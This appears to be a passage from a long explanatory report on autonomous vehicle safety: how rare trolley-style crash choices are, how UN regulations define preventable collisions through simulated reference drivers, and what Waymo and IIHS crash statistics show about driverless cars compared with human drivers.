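Google's cars had covered "millions" of miles when Chatham spoke, according to Techdirt. If that meant three million, his experience was compatible with up to 3.3 million victim choices a year, more than half the number of police-reported crashes. The same experience over 100 million miles would still be compatible with up to 99,000 a year. The true number could be zero. For choices between two deaths, crash statistics give a tighter limit, because there were 36,297 fatal crashes of any kind in 2024.

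Freewheeling uses the last rate in the table to argue that these cases shouldn't be ignored just because they are rare. People drive an estimated 12 trillion miles a year worldwide, so a case that came up once in 12 billion miles would still happen about 1,000 times a year. No driverless fleet has driven close to the 36 billion miles needed to rule out that rate.

The rule also holds only if the miles are typical and somebody would notice a case. Driverless cars have operated mainly in selected cities, so their record provides little evidence about fast rural roads. Nobody systematically records cases where a car could choose whom to hit, and crash reports seldom describe what else the car could have hit.

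The same gap weakens the World Economic Forum article's observation that such collisions never appear in the news or in court decisions. Human drivers cover trillions of miles a year, so the absence of such cases would be strong evidence that they are rare if journalists and judges could recognise when a driver chose whom to hit. But a news report may make a driver who swerved to miss a cyclist and killed a pedestrian look like one who lost control.

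### What people do with two seconds to decide

Researchers can create this situation on purpose in a driving simulator. In *Is Driving Simulation a Viable Method for Examining Drivers’ Ethical Choices?*, Pradhan, Jeong and Ross had 16 drivers complete about ten minutes of uneventful driving before facing a crash. A school bus approached in the opposite lane, too close to leave much time for thought, and a truck pulled out from behind it into the driver's path. The researchers had set the brakes to fail at that moment, so a driver travelling at about 30 mph could hit the truck head-on, swerve right into barriers or swerve left, probably into the bus.

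Fourteen of the 16 pressed the brake. Nine steered left, three steered right and four didn't swerve. In interviews afterwards, all described the crash as sudden, quick or unexpected, but none described it as an ethical choice. Six wished they had responded differently, and most of those wished they had driven more slowly or paid more attention.

The researchers then showed the drivers a video of the scene and asked for the most ethical response. Eleven chose one that would have spared the bus, but only seven had spared it. With so few drivers, the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.29). Pradhan and colleagues doubted that everyone had noticed the school bus. Any drivers who had not noticed it did not meet the fourth condition, so their swerves are not evidence of whom they would have chosen to hit.

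Another experiment, with 32 drivers, shows the same narrowing of attention (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025, *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*). The drivers had two seconds to act in poor visibility, with five pedestrians on one side and either one or none on the other. Many failed to take the less harmful path, even when it was empty. Eye-tracking showed that they glanced left and right less often during the critical interval.

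People do much better when an experiment presents the choice clearly. *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier study that put participants in the cab of a trolley with the middle track blocked, so they had to go left or right. They had 2.5 seconds, and in 96% of trials they saved a group over a single person. In their own experiment, Sütfeld and colleagues showed participants two obstacles in two lanes, drawn at random from objects, animals and people. A scale that gave each obstacle a single value predicted participants' choices well, but severe time pressure made the choices less consistent.

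Participants in these studies knew that a choice was coming, and the experiment had reduced it to left or right. The results therefore show what people prefer. Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure?*, found that using written questions instead of virtual reality had little effect on moral decisions. The surprised drivers give a better idea of what happens on a road, where most people apparently brake and look straight ahead. De Freitas is therefore probably right that human drivers almost never knowingly choose whom to hit. An ADS is less limited in this way because it watches every direction at once and, as Goodall noted, follows logic that its developers wrote long before the crash.

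### Replies to the objection

One reply, from Sütfeld and colleagues (2017), rests on that difference. They point out that a situation any one car is unlikely to meet becomes likely across a fleet, and that every car running the same software will handle it the same way. A larger fleet doesn't raise the number of cases per mile, but a bad rule will lead to the same mistake repeatedly, whereas human drivers who panic will react in different ways.

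Developers didn't need to solve the trolley problem before selling automatic emergency systems, which brake or steer in the last moments before a crash when a human driver fails to. An article on Robohub notes that these systems could conceivably face a choice of whom to hit, and that some are already on the market and saving lives.

Keeling replies that the cases would matter even if they never happened. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which describes a gas whose particles take up no space and collide without losing energy. No such gas exists, but the law is useful for real gases. Invented crashes, which Lin likened to controlled experiments, can be useful in the same way.

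In one of Keeling's examples, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An automated car can brake and let him slide into them, or accelerate into him, which would kill him but save the crowd. A car programmed only to minimise harm would have to ram him. Keeling thinks braking is permissible, so something besides the amount of harm must matter, perhaps the difference between doing harm and allowing it. He uses the example against De Freitas, Anthony and Alvarez, who had called avoiding harm the "main safety goal". But avoiding harm can be the main goal without being the only one, so the example doesn't refute their claim.

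Keeling shows that rarity can't make a case irrelevant to ethics. But rarity should still affect how a company uses its engineers' time, which was Chatham's concern. A month of work on earlier braking will almost certainly save more people than a month on the motorcyclist case.

### Small shifts of risk

The most practical reply is that drivers divide risk between people all the time, even when no crash is imminent. A car that moves 20 centimetres to the left to give a cyclist more room also moves closer to oncoming traffic. Iyad Rahwan, one of the Moral Machine's creators, answered people who dismiss the stark cases as extremely rare by telling Prospect that the trolley problem applies to regular driving. Anthony and De Freitas similarly conceded that developers may teach cars to prioritize detecting and avoiding pedestrians over parked cars, and that ethical choices would enter the programming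 in that sense.

Freewheeling goes further and counts any driving situation that forces a choice between harms as a trolley case. The author's father once ran over a rabbit on an icy road rather than risk a skid that might have killed them both. Trolley cases are common under this definition, but only because it covers much more than De Freitas was denying. The rabbit case is better described as a driver accepting one harm to avoid a small chance of a worse one.

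Tiny shifts in risk can still add up to as much harm as the dramatic cases, even if no single manoeuvre looks like a decision about anyone's life. Suppose, for illustration, that once in every mile a driver's choice of position or speed moves a one-in-ten-billion risk of death from one person to another. That is less than 1% of the average risk of a death per mile. Over 3.294 trillion miles, these shifts would determine who died in about 330 cases a year, nearly the same as the 340 victim choices in the first table.

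People have preferences about these shifts too. In a representative survey in Germany, Krügel found that participants wanted automated cars to do more than avoid collisions, and that they would accept some risk themselves to benefit other road users. He calls this a "continuous trolley problem" because the car can take any position along a range instead of one of two tracks.

Nobody appears to have counted either the stark choices or the small shifts, even in 2025 and 2026. Recent work has concentrated on how people judge driving decisions. For example, NC State's *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions?* (2025) describes a technique for studying moral decisions in driving, which researchers tested on philosophers. A count would have to come from the cars' logs. A developer could replay each emergency, check whether the planner had two available manoeuvres that endangered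 different people, and do the same for a sample of ordinary miles. The developer would first have to decide how small a difference in risk was worth counting.

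## Who decides whether a crash was preventable, and by what measure?

A *preventable crash* is one that a specified reference driver would have avoided in the same situation. Regulators have already had to specify such a driver. The first UN regulation on automated driving does this partly with a simulated person who has fixed reaction times and a fixed braking rate.

### The rule for automated lane keeping

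The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which writes technical rules that many countries adopt. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) covers automated lane keeping systems, which control a car's steering and speed on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing lanes of traffic. The original text limited these systems to 60 km/h. The regulation came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record.

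Its central requirement is that the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The manufacturer must demonstrate this to a technical service, the body that inspects and tests vehicles for the approval authority.

The requirement gives no number for "foreseeable" or "preventable". Elsewhere, the regulation bases the line between preventable and unpreventable crashes on the simulated performance of a "skilled and attentive human driver". In situations the regulation doesn't spell out, the system must reduce risk at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could.

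These phrases differ slightly in meaning. Skill and attention matter most once a danger has appeared, but a careful driver also slows down beside a school before any child steps out. Engineers call responding to a danger "crash avoidance" and acting before one appears "conflict avoidance", though the border between them is vague. A test that starts when the danger appears can measure only crash avoidance.

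The regulation also forbids the car from crossing the lane marking during an evasive manoeuvre. A car that obeys this rule can't avoid a crash by swerving into an empty lane alongside, as a person might.

### Competent and careful

The World Forum adopted rules for automated driving systems in general on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It adopted two instruments, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, because countries belong to different treaties. Regulation 185 will bind the parties to one treaty unless they object or opt out. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that countries in the other treaty, including the United States, must first pass the global regulation through their own procedures.

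According to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), both instruments require an ADS to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly calls for safety principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". British courts already judge people charged with careless or dangerous driving against the standard of a competent and careful driver, though they apply it to one person's conduct and don't need a simulation.

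The new UN rules leave much of the measuring to manufacturers. The co-chair of the drafting group described them as relying more on company safety management, monitoring in service and a *safety case* than on strict tests with pass marks, according to session reports attached to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough.

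UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* proposes treating the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers should explain how they apply it, and may use a reference driver, a standard for the car's behaviour or a combination. The guidance does not presume that any approach is better than another. The World Forum may adopt guidance on the new rules in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

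Consumer Reports (2026) had objected to the draft in February. The organization accepted the hypothetical driver as a starting point but said it was not enough without objective criteria that manufacturers could certify against and regulators could check. It also warned that a safety case could become a company's unreviewed statement about itself, particularly in the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

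The flexibility has a purpose, since a robotaxi in a city and a truck on a motorway face different hazards. But two manufacturers could choose different reference drivers, and one could classify a crash as preventable while the other classifies the same crash as unavoidable. The result therefore depends heavily on the numbers used to define the reference driver.

### From 63 hours of driving to a limit

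De Gelder and Op den Camp, of the Dutch institute TNO, make the most explicit attempt to supply such numbers in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023). They treat a situation as reasonably foreseeable if drivers meet it more often than some threshold rate.

The method begins with *exposure*, meaning how often a type of situation occurs per hour of driving. Twenty experienced drivers each drove an instrumented car along a 50-km route six times, for a total of 63 hours. The recordings contained 1,300 cases of a vehicle ahead braking, or 20.6 an hour; 297 cut-ins, in which another vehicle moved into the driver's lane just ahead; and 291 approaches to a slower vehicle.

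Next, the researchers describe each case with a few parameters. For a braking vehicle, these are its initial speed, the share of that speed it loses and its average deceleration. From the recorded values, they estimate how the parameters are distributed, then look for a range that satisfies

exposure × probability of falling outside the range = threshold

With a threshold of 0.1 cases an hour, or one in ten hours of driving, the probability for braking vehicles is 0.1/20.6, about 0.5%, so the foreseeable range must cover 99.5% of cases. With a threshold of 0.01 an hour, it must cover 99.95%.

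The limit is hard to estimate because it lies among the rarest cases, where there is little data. De Gelder and Op den Camp tried two methods. The first replaces every recorded case with a small bell curve and adds the curves together, which spreads some probability beyond anything recorded. The second uses only the most extreme tenth of cases (for braking, those above 1.18 m/s²) and fits them with a distribution that statistical theory recommends for extremes.

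| Situation and limit | Threshold per hour | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes: highest average deceleration | 0.1 | 3.01 m/s² | 2.34 m/s² |
| | 0.01 | 5.41 m/s² | 3.36 m/s² |
| Cut-in: lowest speed of the other vehicle, as a share of the car's own | 0.1 | 70% | 81% |
| | 0.01 | 10% | 42% |
| Slower vehicle ahead: lowest speed, as a share of the car's own | 0.1 | 50% | 62% |
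| | 0.01 | 13% | 27% |

At a threshold of 0.01, a driver ahead who brakes at an average of 4 m/s² is foreseeable under the first estimate and unforeseeable under the second. Learner drivers are taught to expect emergency stops and stationary cars in the lane ahead, but an emergency stop averaging 7 m/s² is beyond every limit in the table, and so is a stationary car, since its speed is 0%.

The researchers chose these thresholds only for illustration and suggest that a widely deployed system might need a much lower one. At a threshold of 0.01, a fleet of 1,000 cars each driving ten hours a day would meet about 100 cases a day beyond the threshold for each type of situation. But lower thresholds need more data. The hours of recording required are roughly one divided by the threshold, which is 100 hours for 0.01, more than the study had, and a million hours for one in a million. The recordings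 also came from one route, by day and in good weather, so they are of little use for judging what is foreseeable on a wet night.

### Would the reference driver have crashed?

De Gelder and Op den Camp simulate a driver to decide which foreseeable collisions are preventable. They start from the Intelligent Driver Model plus, a standard formula for following another car. A driver simulated with the original formula never crashes, because it reacts instantly and brakes as hard as necessary. They give the driver a random reaction time averaging 0.92 seconds, limit its braking to 6 m/s² and make it respond only to vehicles within 150 metres.

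The simulated human driver has a target gap of 1.2 seconds to the vehicle ahead, which is shorter than the 1.6-second minimum that Regulation 157 sets for an automated car at 60 km/h.

The researchers ran 10,000 simulations of each situation, drawing the parameters from the first estimate. The driver crashed nine times behind a braking vehicle, 24 times in cut-ins and never when approaching a slower vehicle. They then used importance sampling, which simulates dangerous cases more often and corrects for their overrepresentation. The estimated crash rates were about one in 1,280 braking cases, one in 485 cut-ins and one in 390,000 approaches, though the last figure is very uncertain.

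Multiplying these probabilities by the exposures gives a crash about every 39 hours, or every 2,300 miles at 60 mph. Real American drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, average about 300,000 miles per police-reported crash. Counting unreported minor collisions would narrow the gap, but a large gap would remain.

A driver that crashes this often is hardly skilled and attentive, and an ADS that only matched it would be dangerous. The crash rate may be high partly because the first estimate contains more extreme cases than real traffic does. The modelled driver also can't steer around anything or take account of traffic beyond the vehicle ahead. De Gelder and Op den Camp call the work a proof of concept and warn that the results depend strongly on the driver model.

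Their other measure judges one exact situation at a time. They repeat the simulation, with new random reaction times, until they are 99% sure whether the driver crashes more than half the time, or until they reach 100 runs. If the driver does crash more than half the time, the collision is not reasonably preventable. For example, if the vehicle ahead loses 85% of its speed at an average of 5 m/s², the collision is preventable when that vehicle starts at 20 m/s (45 mph) but not at 30 m/s (67 mph).

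Excusing an ADS when more than half of the simulated drivers crash is also a choice. This rule excuses a crash that 40% of them would have avoided. A stricter regulator could excuse the ADS only when at least 90% of them crash.

An ADS judged on its average across a whole type of situation can do worse than the reference driver in some cases if it does better in others. For instance, it could meet the standard by reacting faster to trucks that cut in and slower to motorcycles, which would move risk onto motorcyclists. Judging each situation separately would prevent this, but de Gelder and Op den Camp point out that it could delay the introduction of cars that would make the roads safer overall. They say it is an open question whether the public would accept the average.

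### How the reference drivers are built

Regulation 157 originally contained two standards for a cut-in. One is a formula in the main text based on the *time to collision*, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. The system must avoid the crash if the time to collision is more than

*v*/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where *v* is the closing speed. This is the stopping-distance formula from earlier, divided by speed, with a reaction time of 0.35 seconds and braking at 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the system must cope with any gap over 11.8 metres, measured when the other car's front tyre is 30 cm over the lane marking. The rule applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds by then.

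The other standard, set out in an annex, is a simulated human driver. This driver notices a cut-in once the other car has drifted 37.5 cm from the centre of its lane, takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the driver needs a gap of about 21 metres at the moment of noticing to avoid a collision, and the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before braking starts.

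If the other car crosses the line 0.72 seconds after that moment, the simulated human driver needs a gap of 13.8 metres at the line to avoid a crash, two metres more than the formula requires. A cut-in that leaves 13 metres is preventable according to the formula but not according to the simulation, although both are part of the same regulation.

In both standards, the driver either does nothing or brakes fully. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, criticises such models for ignoring defensive driving. The centre's own alternative, the Fuzzy Safety Model, rates the danger from 0 to 1 and brakes in proportion, so it can slow down before there is an emergency. A 2022 amendment added this model to the regulation alongside the simulated human.

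Waymo built its reference driver, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), from recordings of people in real conflicts. It represents a driver who is never drunk, drowsy or looking at a phone. To model its reaction time, Waymo's researchers marked when the first sign of trouble appeared in each recording and when the danger became unmistakable, then fitted people's response times to the interval between the two. NIEON therefore responds quickly to a pedestrian who darts into the road and more slowly to a car that drifts across a line.

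NIEON's response timing is more realistic than a fixed delay, but someone has to judge when the conflict first became visible. The model also covers how people respond to a conflict but doesn't specify how fast a careful driver would have been going when it began.

Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, doesn't try to imitate people. It is a set of rules for the automated car, including a minimum distance to the vehicle ahead:

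*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*

Here *v* is the car's own speed and *u* is the speed of the vehicle ahead. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the vehicle ahead brakes at its assumed maximum, *B*, while the car behind accelerates at its assumed maximum, *a*, for its reaction time *t* and then brakes at its assumed minimum, *b*. A car that keeps this distance and responds as the rules require can't run into the vehicle ahead unless one of the assumptions fails. If a crash happens anyway, whoever broke the rules is responsible under RSS.

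The safe following distance depends heavily on the limits chosen. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 25 m/s (56 mph), with *t* = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s². If the car behind is expected to brake at 4 m/s² or more, it must stay 58 metres back. If it is expected to brake at 6 m/s² or more, 30 metres is enough. The physics is the same in both cases, and the distances differ only because someone chose a different value for how hard a following car should be expected to brake.

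### Do the official models drive like careful people?

Olleja (2024), in *Towards More Reliable Pre-Crash Virtual Safety Assessment*, tested the Regulation 157 models against what people did in near-crash cut-ins, where a collision was imminent but the people involved avoided it. Olleja used counterfactual simulation, which replaces the human driver's response in a recorded event with the model's.

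Neither model behaved like the competent and careful driver it is meant to represent. The simulated human generally responded later than the people had, while the Fuzzy Safety Model reacted substantially earlier, which Olleja considered unlike human behaviour. This is roughly what one would expect from their designs, since the simulated human has to wait out its fixed delays and the Fuzzy Safety Model can start braking before a situation becomes critical.

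The late model is more worrying. If a reference driver reacts later than ordinary people do, some crashes that people would have avoided will count as unpreventable, and an ADS could have those crashes without breaking the rule.

The comparison is biased, though, because near-crashes include only drivers who avoided a crash. Those who reacted too late in similar situations are in the crash statistics instead, so the recorded drivers were probably quicker or luckier than average. A model of a typical attentive driver could look slow beside them. Olleja concludes that regulators should validate such models on several types of data. In the same thesis, crashes simulated from near-crashes and everyday driving were much less severe than real ones, which is another reason not to rely on near-crashes alone.

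The early model is easier to defend. A regulator could reasonably say that it sets a standard, since careful people ought to brake early, and that it isn't meant to describe how people actually drive. But the regulator could then no longer claim that the model shows what a human driver would have done. A company could compare its car with the late model and report that the car "outperformed a careful human", even though the same car might fail against the early model.

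### Choosing the threshold and the driver

De Gelder and Op den Camp write that nobody can objectively say which method of estimating the foreseeable range gives the better outcome, because "there is no objective truth". But how often drivers brake harder than 4 m/s² on a given route is a fact, and a few thousand more hours of recorded driving would show which method's estimate was closer.

Recorded driving data cannot determine how rare a situation must be before a manufacturer may ignore it. If the threshold is one case in ten hours, cars reach the road sooner, but other road users bear the risk of the rarer situations left out. If it is one in a million hours, the manufacturer has to do far more work, and people who would have been safer in the new cars wait longer for them. Choosing a threshold means weighing one group's safety against another's, which is a *value judgement* that facts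 alone do not settle.

The choice of driver is the same sort of decision. Researchers can measure how quickly attentive people brake, and Olleja's test shows that a model can get this wrong. But someone still has to decide whether the standard should be the typical attentive driver or the best one in ten, and how much a careful driver should slow down for a child who may not be there.

Experts also debate whom the car must protect. In May 2026, an expert from Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the UN definition of "other road user". Some other experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the proposal to a later meeting, according to UNECE's session reports.

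The reaction times and braking rates in Regulation 157 are at least public, so anyone can work out which crashes it counts as unpreventable and object. Under the 2026 rules, a manufacturer can choose its own reference driver and threshold, and other road users may never see either.

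## Do automated cars react better than people in an emergency?

An automated car can do better than a person in an emergency by noticing the danger sooner, braking sooner after noticing it, or choosing a better manoeuvre. It can also drive in a way that prevents the emergency, which doesn't require fast reactions. There is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, weaker evidence on how much of the difference comes from reactions, and little evidence on whether the cars choose better manoeuvres.

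### How people respond to a surprise

People respond fastest when they know what is coming. Green (2000), in *How Long Does It Take to Stop?*, reviewed braking experiments and estimated that a driver who expects a signal takes 0.70 to 0.75 seconds to reach the brake pedal. Drivers take about 1.25 seconds to respond to the brake lights of a car ahead, and about 1.5 seconds when an object suddenly moves into their path. At 30 mph, a driver surprised by such an object travels about ten metres further before braking than one who was ready.

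Measured reaction time also depends on when timing starts. Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016), in *A Farewell to Brake Reaction Times?*, analysed recordings of 116 crashes and 241 near-crashes in which one vehicle approached another from behind. Drivers typically began braking less than a second after the situation became visibly urgent, and sooner still when it was more urgent. Someone who takes two seconds to respond to distant brake lights may have had no reason to hurry. An ADS that brakes as soon as those lights come on has a shorter reaction time but is only a little safer as a result.

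Inattention is a bigger problem than slow reflexes. A driver who glances at a phone for two seconds at 30 mph covers 27 metres without looking, and the most common driver error in the causation survey was failing to recognise a hazard. An ADS never looks away, but a truck can still block its view. In February 2024, a Waymo in San Francisco hit a cyclist who had followed a large truck through a junction and then turned left across the Waymo's path. The truck had hidden the cyclist from the Waymo, according to Wessling (2026) in *NHTSA to investigate Waymo after an AV hit a child*.

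Some drivers never brake in an emergency. In the simulator experiment by Pradhan and colleagues, two of the 16 drivers didn't touch the brake pedal. With so few drivers, the true share could be anywhere between about 2% and 38%. Police reports are a poor guide to how often this happens, because an officer who arrives later often can't tell whether a driver braked, and anti-lock brakes leave few skid marks.

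Adams (1994), in *Review of the Literature on Obstacle Avoidance Maneuvers*, found that drivers also tend to brake even when steering would have avoided the obstacle. Twelve of Pradhan's 16 drivers did swerve, but their brakes had failed, which probably made swerving more common than it would be on a road. Given the stopping and swerving distances compared earlier, the preference for braking matters little in town, but at 60 mph a swerve may be the only way to miss someone.

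An ADS could in principle choose between the two manoeuvres better than a person, but fleet statistics count the crashes that happened and don't show which manoeuvres prevented others. A machine can also react quickly and then make a bad decision. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) recalls that in 2023 a robotaxi from General Motors' Cruise dragged a woman 20 feet after a human driver had struck her.

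### Waymo's simulated crashes

Before its cars had driven far enough to produce meaningful crash statistics, Waymo tested its software on past crashes involving human drivers. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) at Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, then simulated the company's software in place of a human driver.

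In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and no crash followed. This is weak evidence that the software reacts better than people, because it can prevent some crashes without reacting to anything. For example, if a driver caused a crash by running a red light, software that obeys red lights will prevent it.

The other 39 simulations are closer to a test of emergency driving, because the software replaced the driver who had to respond to somebody else's mistake. It prevented 32 of these crashes (82%) and made four less severe. In the remaining three, another vehicle hit the simulated Waymo from behind and the outcome didn't change.

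The set includes only fatal crashes, so it leaves out people who faced a similar conflict and escaped. Comparing the software with the drivers who crashed therefore makes human driving look worse than it is. In 2022, the Waymo team added a fairer comparison, NIEON, its model of a sober driver who is always watching the conflict. NIEON prevented 62.5% of the crashes it had to respond to and cut the risk of serious injury by 84%. The Waymo software prevented 75% and cut the risk by 93%.

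Most of the improvement over the real drivers therefore came from paying attention, which a person can do too. The software did better still in the simulation, but that result rests on few cases. Even if the team had used all 39 responding drivers, a difference of 12.5 percentage points would be only about five crashes. The difference in injury risk is more striking, with 7% of the original risk remaining under the software and 16% under NIEON.

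Waymo wrote the software, the model of a human driver used for comparison, and the papers. The findings also depend on how well a simulation reproduces what real sensors would have detected. The results are now mainly of historical interest, because Waymo has since changed its software and its cars have driven enough miles for researchers to count actual crashes.

### Crashes per mile

According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Kusano and colleagues at Waymo first compared the company's crashes with human benchmarks over 7.1 million driverless miles. Per mile, the cars had 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes with any reported injury. In a second comparison, which covered 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

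By the end of June 2026, Waymo's total had reached about 271 million miles in Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports how many fewer crashes its cars had than human drivers would have had over the same distance, both as a number and as a percentage. For serious injuries, it reports 55 fewer crashes, a 95% reduction, which implies about 58 crashes for human drivers and about three for Waymo.

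| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,026 | 185 | 82% | 79–84% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 435 | 78 | 82% | 78–86% |
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The ranges are calculated from the counts and allow only for chance. They assume that crashes happen independently and that the human benchmark is exactly right. Under those assumptions the results are strong, because three more serious crashes would double Waymo's rate and still leave it about 90% below the human benchmark.

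Deaths are too rare for a similar comparison. At the national average, 271 million miles of traffic produce about three fatal crashes. The Los Angeles Times describes fatal crashes involving a Waymo in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas, and the Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them.

The best check by outsiders is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the IIHS study behind the 68% reduction mentioned earlier. Until 2025, federal rules made companies report even scrapes that most people would never report to the police, so the researchers read the account of each crash from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. For example, they counted a crash if an airbag went off, but not if somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. Only 22% of 736 crashes on public roads qualified, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars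 crash less often than people* (2026).

That left Waymo's cars with 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers in the same places. Waymo's rate was between about 60% and 76% lower, allowing for chance in the count of 64.

What a reasonable person would report is a matter of opinion, but at the human rate Waymo would have had 203 such crashes, so the researchers would have to have wrongly left out 139 to erase the difference. The true gap may be wider, because IIHS notes that about half of all crashes go unreported, which makes the human rate too low.

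Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but that figure is based on few crashes. Streetsblog USA suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable.

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often per mile than human drivers did. Constant attention probably helps, but so does a longer following distance, since a car that leaves more room may never need to brake hard. Single-vehicle crashes were 85% less frequent. Many of these happen when a person speeds, drinks or falls asleep, so a car can avoid them without reacting better in an emergency.

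Other vehicles also ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into human-driven ones. Good reactions are less able to explain this, since a stopped car can do little about a driver approaching from behind. Smooth braking could account for some of the difference, and so could easier roads, hours or weather. Easier conditions would also make Waymo's other results look better. A severe test is to assume that the whole 40% came from easier conditions and that these lowered every type of crash equally. Waymo's overall crash rate would then be 53% of the human rate (0.32/0.60), a reduction of 47% instead of 68%. The reduction in Waymo's cars running into the back of others would fall only from 91% to 85%.

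Independent researchers designed and wrote the study, but they relied on Waymo's mileage figures and on the companies' own accounts of their crashes. They found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, but couldn't calculate a crash rate for either because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. The results therefore can't be extended to automated cars in general.

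These findings also cannot be extended to every road. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the data come only from urban streets mapped in advance. IIHS president David Harkey said his conclusion applied only at the present "limited scale" and that the federal reporting system could not keep track of a large expansion. His researchers had to read the reports by hand, a method that Teoh and colleagues call unsustainable as the fleets grow.

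### Compared with which human?

These statistics average over all human drivers, including those who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. A sober person deciding whether to drive or take a robotaxi may want a comparison with sober, alert drivers instead.

The IIHS analysis of the causation survey attributed 10% of crashes to incapacitation, which allows a crude adjustment. Removing that 10% from the human rate leaves 3.65 crashes per million miles and reduces Waymo's advantage from 68% to 65%. Also removing the 23% of crashes attributed to sensing failures alone leaves 2.72 and an advantage of 53%. The survey is nearly 20 years old and left out minor crashes. The adjustment also slightly understates Waymo's advantage, because its cars too would have had fewer crashes if there were no drunk drivers on the road.

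Newer cars also raise the human benchmark. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study covering 25.3 million Waymo miles. Compared with all human drivers, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Compared with people driving the latest cars with modern driver-assistance systems, the reductions were 86% and 90%. These figures imply that the newest cars had roughly 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the general fleet. Some of these cars brake automatically in an emergency, so the benchmark partly reflects automated reactions as well as human ones.

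Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reports that the online insurer Lemonade examined Tesla's data and cut its rate by 50% for driving with Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. A person is still expected to watch the road while the software drives, so its record reflects the performance of both.

Streetsblog USA objects to using human drivers as the standard, because people drive so badly that beating them is a low bar. It cites the transport researcher Todd Litman, who reports that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit riders. This is a reasonable argument for buses and trains, but it doesn't help decide whether a robotaxi is better than the car it replaces. Streetsblog's complaint that the IIHS study covers only collisions is more useful, because a Waymo that passes a stopped school bus or blocks an ambulance may endanger people without adding to its crash rate.

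### The collision in Santa Monica

Which human driver the car is compared with matters just as much when judging a single crash, such as the one in Santa Monica in January 2026, when a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl. According to the NTSB, the morning was clear and dry, and the car stopped in its lane almost immediately after hitting her. A remote assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. The girl did not need an ambulance.

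Police told reporters that the student had crossed outside a crosswalk and away from an on-duty crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. Police also said at first that nobody was hurt, according to Fox News' *Autonomous Waymo vehicle strikes student near elementary school in Santa Monica, California* (2026), but the federal accounts record minor injuries.

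The two federal agencies describe the street differently. The NTSB describes a queue of cars waiting at a stop sign, while NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) reports that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, with several other double-parked vehicles, other children and a crossing guard nearby. This matters for judging how much warning the car had, because drivers double-park outside a school to let children out, so double-parked cars are a stronger sign of danger than a queue.

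Waymo is the only source for the impact speed. It reported under 6 mph in its blog post and 6 mph in its federal crash report, which is reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026). The NTSB confirms the approach speed of 17 mph but gives no impact speed. Waymo's figure of 14 mph for an attentive human driver is equally hard to verify, as Wessling points out, because the company had not released a video. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, partly to show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

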